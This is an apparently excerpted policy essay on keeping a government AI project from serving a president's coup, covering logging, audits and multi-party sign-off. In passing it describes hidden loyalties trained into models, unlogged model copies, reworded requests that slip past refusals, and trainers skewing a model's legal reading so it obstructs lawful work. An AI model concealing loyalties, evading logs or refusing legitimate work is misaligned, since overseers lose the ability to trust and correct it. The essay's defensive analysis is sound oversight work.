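To prevent exclusive access, Forethought's coup report recommends giving different groups access to different AI abilities. Nearly everyone should get AI help with strategy, or at least auditors, project staff and representatives of all parties. Hacking tools should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Military abilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them. The report also recommends a partnership with companies over nationalization, and says several organizations should be able to sell access to any AI systems a central project trains. A related Lawfare article argues that a secretive, centralized project would concentrate power and undermine public trust in AI.

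Sharing access to the AI could increase the risk of theft. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that AI agents with access to sensitive data create new openings for attackers, and that classified networks reduce this danger without removing it. But access can be shared without copying the weights. Most users need only an account, which the project can monitor and close. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says it is unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. Probably only a few agencies need access to an ability as dangerous as attacking a power grid, and other overseers could read the records of its use.

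Several suppliers could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, but a president who can choose freely among them can also pick the most obliging one. *OpenAI-DoW Deal* (Kara, 2026) describes how the Pentagon completed its February 2026 agreement with OpenAI right after it moved against Anthropic. Requiring both companies' systems to check sensitive work would be safer than requiring agencies to have two suppliers.

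### Records that one office cannot delete

Under Forethought's policy list, agencies would have to log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious activity, ideally to a court or a congressional committee. AI should in principle be easier to audit than officials, because it creates written records as it works and other AI systems can search them. Logs would also help reviewers notice problems in tasks that look harmless one at a time, since they could see a month of an aide's requests together.

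The agency, the company and GAO could each hold a copy of the logs, so that no single office could delete every copy. A complete record of what officials asked a secret model would be valuable to foreign spies, so GAO's copy could stay encrypted until a flag or a subpoena gave GAO a reason to read it.

A president could claim executive privilege over the flagged log entries, or run another copy of the model with logging switched off. White House records also come under a separate law that gives the president much more control over them. Congress would have to require whoever ran the computers to keep logs, wherever the user worked, and have inspectors check that the logging worked. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* points out that there is no public, independent way to tell whether the safeguards in a classified AI contract work.

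### Models that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites as precedent the legal rule that people who act on someone else's behalf must still obey the law themselves. This rule stops employers from profiting by having others do illegal work for them.

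An article in Lawfare discusses Justice Sotomayor's example of a president who orders SEAL Team 6 to kill a rival. The sailors would have a legal duty to refuse and might go to prison if they obeyed. The threat of prison would not deter an AI agent, so it would refuse only if someone had trained it to.

Hard questions remain about which laws a model should follow and how sure it must be that an order would break one. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (May 2026) described law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable". The law also has gaps. Agencies can buy location data about Americans that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect, so a law-following model might agree to track the rival candidate's movements. The statute's ban on political use would have to cover such tracking.

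Someone also has to decide what the law means, and that person could become very powerful. Forethought's coup report considers three ways an AI model could interpret its rules. It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote them, but the writers might have intentions that nobody else could see. It could defer to a committee or court, but a committee that every AI system obeyed could seize power itself. Or it could interpret the text on its own, but it might then act on a loophole nobody had noticed. The report recommends testing models on an enormous number of strange cases, but doesn't claim that this would solve the problem.

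The most likely danger in a president's project is that the model would defer to his lawyers. A model that did so in 1985 would have accepted the secret legal opinion that cleared the National Security Council's work for the contras. It would be safer to let the model use its legal judgment only to decline orders and report them. Its trainers could still skew its reading of the law to obstruct lawful work, which would do real harm in a war, but they could not use that reading to make the model act against anyone.

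A president could also order engineers to remove the training. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose public procedures for changing a model's rules, monitoring whenever someone removes a guarantee, and minimal access to the altered version. They want to reassure foreign governments, but the same steps would also warn Congress. They caution that a method for making a model's behavior permanent could lock in malicious principles.

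If someone has trained a model to hide a loyalty, its refusals in a test prove little. Forethought's coup report therefore recommends that independent auditors examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. Any later training would change the model's fingerprint and require another audit.

### No single signature

The last rule is that no one person can authorize training or deployment. In the coup report's version of this rule, different teams control different stages of development, several people review all the code, and a model without safeguards may need permission from more than one person. This would make it much harder for an executive or an aide to secretly build a loyalty into the model.

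A signature requirement would do little if the president could dismiss everyone who had to sign. Congress cannot solve this by requiring a signature from one of its committees, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a chamber of Congress cannot veto executive decisions by itself. Requiring a company's signature is more promising, since the president cannot fire its staff. The coup report favors contracts that let either the company or the government block a particularly dangerous deployment.

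The Pentagon would reasonably object that a supplier with a veto could interfere in a war. The contract could limit the veto to training new versions and removing safeguards, and leave military operations to officers.

### The same order in a project with rules

If the aide tried again under these rules, the model would refuse to search the candidate's messages, and GAO and the intelligence committees would receive the logged request.

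He might then rewrite the request as a counterintelligence question, asking whether foreign agents had contacted the candidate. That can be a legitimate question, so the model might not recognize the trick. The project would need a special rule for requests about candidates and members of Congress, such as requiring a court order and a second official's approval. Reviewers who saw both requests together would have good reason to be suspicious.

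Next the president might ask for the version without safeguards. The agency's official refuses to sign, and the president replaces her with someone who agrees, but the company still refuses. If the president orders the agency to destroy its log, the company and GAO still have copies, and a committee can subpoena the company.

The president could still take the messages to a company outside the project. The rules would apply there only if Congress had written them to cover every frontier model that officials use. He might also defy the law openly and dare Congress to respond. But several people who don't work for him would know what he was doing, and some of them could cut off the project's funding.

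### What could start without a new law

A binding board, an expiry date and a spending ban all need a statute. The table shows some measures that do not.

| Measure | Who could adopt it now | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse unlawful or partisan orders | AI companies | The companies |
| Contracts requiring logs and a second signature | A company and an agency | Both together, or the agency by changing supplier |
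| No waived programs for AI-derived weapons, as Patell and Guest suggest | Defense secretary | Defense secretary |
| Technical experts on committee staffs | House and Senate committees | The committees, though agencies can withhold access |
| Logging throughout the executive branch | President | President |

Companies could also review their own government contracts. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal for Google, would ban certain uses and create a seven-seat review body. The cloud division, which sells to the government, would get only two seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days. The body's discussions would be confidential under attorney-client privilege. This confidentiality might make the plan easier for executives to accept, but it could also keep Congress from learning what the government had asked for and why the body had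 objected.

No single company's rules can stop a president from going to a competitor. Forethought's policy list suggests that researchers across the industry individually pledge not to work on certain uses. A president who changed suppliers might then find that the next company's engineers had made the same pledge. Manhattan Project scientists organized in a similar way in 1945, when they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy. AI researchers would lose much of their bargaining power if AI learned to do their jobs, so they have a reason to organize soon.
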